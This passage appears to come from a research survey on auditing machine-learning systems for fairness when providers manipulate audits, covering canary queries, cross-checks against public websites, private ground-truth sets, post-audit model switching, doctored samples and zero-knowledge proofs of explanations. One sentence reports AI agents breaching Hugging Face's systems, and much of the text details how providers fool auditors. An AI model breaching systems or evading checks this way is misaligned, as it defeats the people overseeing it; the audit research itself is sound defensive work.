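Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of each gap and that the auditor checked half of the candidate set. They calculated the number of false answers from their formulas, without staging any audits, and put it into the canary formula. The published percentages match q = 0.8. The table shows some of the results for 50 canaries.

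| Data and protected attribute | Real gap | False answers, known cases | False answers, hidden subset | Detection, known cases | Detection, hidden subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card customers, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Florida criminal records, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Florida criminal records, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
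| Twitter posts, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In all of these settings, the theorem's margin was larger than the tolerance, so the calculation assumes the provider erases the whole gap instead of half, which doubles the share of false answers. A shrewder provider would erase less. For race in the Florida records, ordinary sampling theory suggests that 94 false answers would pass the fairness test 80% of the time, the rate the paper assumes the provider wants. Fifty canaries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time instead of 90%, a much smaller improvement over the 68% for known cases.

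Detection was poor for the Twitter posts because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data. Godinot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced groups and large candidate sets.

The cryptography requires little time or data. Fetching one answer from a 128 KiB table, which has room for a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the one-time preparation of the table.

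Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider still knows the candidate set. It could run a fairer model on all 2,000 candidates and its usual model on customers, and only the canaries could expose this. The auditor could avoid this problem by sending encrypted applications, which the provider's model would process without decrypting. But that is much slower and often requires changing the model.

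### A second source

An auditor can collect many canaries at once from a channel that the provider doesn't connect with the audit. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues compare the answers from the audit interface with what ordinary users see on the public website. They cite discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official research interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

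If the two sources use the same data, one mismatch is enough to show that something is wrong. But they often use different data. For example, a recruiter's audit interface might have a field for gender while its website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, which worked for 94.2% of the people in the test data. Wrong guesses would then cause mismatches in about 5.8% of cases even if the provider were honest, so the auditor reports a problem only if the mismatch rate is clearly higher.

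In a simulation of this, a model trained on 1994 census data gave women favourable results only 24% as often as men. On the audit interface, the provider changed 32% of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, enough to reach the 80% benchmark. When the auditor cross-checked 127 of 750 queries, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, it detected the manipulation every time but estimated fairness much less precisely.

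The paper's own formula gives a higher chance of detection. It predicts about 43 mismatches in 127 checks, compared with 7 for an honest provider, which would make detection almost certain. The estimate may be higher because the formula applies the 32% to every case, although the provider falsified only women's results.

The auditor has to measure the error rate of its guesses itself, because a provider that supplied this rate could exaggerate it and pass off false answers as guessing errors. The method also fails if the provider recognises the auditor on the public website, so auditors may have to change their IP addresses and imitate normal users.

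### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor without a second channel may still know what good answers look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a private set of cases with correct outcomes and flags a provider whose answers are wrong too often. Suppose a lender's model is right 90% of the time and has a gap of 20 points. To erase the gap in a balanced audit, the lender must change 10% of its answers. If it picks them at random, nine in ten of them were right before, so its error rate rises from 10% to 18%.

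An auditor who accepts error rates up to 15% would notice, but not one who accepts up to 20% because they don't know how accurate the model is. The lender can also keep the increase smaller by changing the answers it is least sure of.

The dataset has to stay private. The paper proves that if a provider knows what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that look both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. FRAUD-Detect, the test that compares a substitute's errors across groups, has this weakness because the auditor forms its expectations by querying the provider's own model.

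### Switching models after the audit

A provider can also answer every query truthfully and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far it can go if the new model has to repeat the audited decisions but may differ everywhere else. The gap between the groups can grow by at least:

(N − B) / s_max

N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of decisions the auditor checks, and s_max is the size of the larger group.

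For example, a lender might have 500 applicants in each group and approve 60% outside G and 40% in G. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 people it refused outside G and refusing the 200 it approved in G, so N is 400. If the auditor checks 100 of these 400 people, the gap can still grow by 300/500, from 20 points to 80. A random sample of 100 applicants would include only about 40 of them, so the gap could grow even more.

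No lender would want such a model, since it would approve nearly everyone in one group regardless of risk. The bound applies to a company with no limits on what its model can do. In experiments with ordinary model types, the gap grew by less than the bound, and larger audits reduced the growth without eliminating it. An auditor can repeat the audit at unannounced times or require the company to commit to its model.

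### Samples that the provider selects

Some auditors receive a sample of the provider's records instead of querying the system. The provider can then pick or alter records until the sample looks fair. Lafargue and colleagues tested whether a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset would notice this. The authority draws many random samples of the same size and measures how much each differs from the full data. If the provider's sample differs more than 95% of the random samples do, the authority rejects it. The researchers used seven checks in total, combining several such measures with a standard statistical test.

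The measure of fairness was the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable results, with 0.8 as the benchmark. For each way of doctoring the data, the simulated provider drew 100 samples at a time and kept the fairest one that passed all seven checks.

| Data | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 census, income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
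| Newer US population data, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Newer US population data, employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Newer US population data, travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The provider could usually pass if it started close to the benchmark. The fraud data are an exception, because only about 1% of the outcomes are positive, so changing a few records shifts the ratio a lot. Larger samples always helped the authority, but it is better for the auditor to draw the sample, as Lafargue and colleagues also recommend. Their tests require access to the full dataset, and an authority that has it can calculate the true ratio directly.

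### Proving that an explanation came from the committed model

Goyal and colleagues found that false answers were easier to detect with access to a model's internal layers, but providers resist granting it. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the outside investigators had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved.

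*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. Each recipient then gets a decision, an explanation, and a proof that the explanation came from the committed weights, so the provider could not explain a substitute model instead. A provider that used one model for auditors and another for customers would need two commitments, and anyone who compared them would see that they differ.

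ExpProof produces explanations with LIME. The provider commits to a secret number, the recipient sends a second number, and their sum determines which random cases LIME uses. This stops the provider from rerunning LIME until the cases give a convenient result. To save time, the proof only checks that LIME's linear model is the best fit, rather than repeating the search for it.

For neural networks with standard LIME, each proof was at most 13 KB. It took at most 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and at most 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, a lender that sends 4,000 refusals a year would need at most 100 hours of computing a year to produce the proofs.

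Even with the proof, the committed model may discriminate. The provider may also have chosen the model, or the settings of the explanation program, for convenient results before committing, and only a pre-registered plan would address that. The proof covers only the data that entered the calculation. If a lender adds a credit agency's figure that the applicant never sees, the applicant cannot check it. An employee or a separate rule may also overrule the model.

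### Using these methods on counterfactual explanations

None of these works tested counterfactual explanations. ExpProof comes closest with a variant called BorderLIME, which moves away from the applicant's data in several random directions, in small fixed steps, until the decision changes, and keeps the closest case it finds. That case is a counterfactual, but BorderLIME uses it only as the starting point for LIME. BorderLIME also tries only some directions, so it may miss a much smaller change that would alter the decision.

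Commitments should also work for checking that a counterfactual is valid. The lender would have to prove that its committed model refuses the applicant and approves the altered case. This proof covers only two decisions, whereas LIME needs many, so it would probably take less computation. Because the proof would start from the applicant's own data, the lender could not secretly add the small adjustment that gave favoured applicants easier recourse in Slack and colleagues' attack. Proving that no smaller change would lead to approval is much harder, since the proof would have to cover an exact search.

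Canaries and second sources also need little adaptation. The auditor requests an explanation through the audit interface and compares it with the letter sent to a real customer with the same data. As with ordinary replay, the auditor needs a baseline for how often an honest lender's explanations differ. The tests for doctored samples could treat the features named in each letter as extra columns of data and compare the sample with all the letters. A private set of correct outcomes can help reveal false decisions during a replay, but it is less useful here because it does not show which of many valid explanations the lender should have given.

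The protocol with hidden queries needs the most change. Its table would have to hold explanations as well as decisions. To replay an explanation, the auditor also needs the decision on the altered case, and asking for it openly would reveal which letter is under test. The lender would therefore have to decide a grid of variants of each application in advance. With 1,000 applications, 20 income levels and both groups, the grid would have 40,000 cases and take up about 40 MiB at 1 KiB per case. Fetching an answer from a table three times that size took 28 milliseconds.

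Hiding which queries belong to the audit would probably help less here than in a fairness audit. Suppose 20% of a lender's letters are false, and the auditor raises the alarm at six failures in 60 letters. A lender that knows the sample expects 12 failures and needs to hide seven to stay below the threshold, or about 12% of the results. If it doesn't know the sample, it has to hide about 16% to have a 95% chance of passing. A search for incoherent pairs allows no failures, because one pair is enough for a finding. The lender has to falsify one answer per pair whether or not it knows the sample, so hiding the queries doesn't raise the share of false answers or make the canaries more likely to find one.
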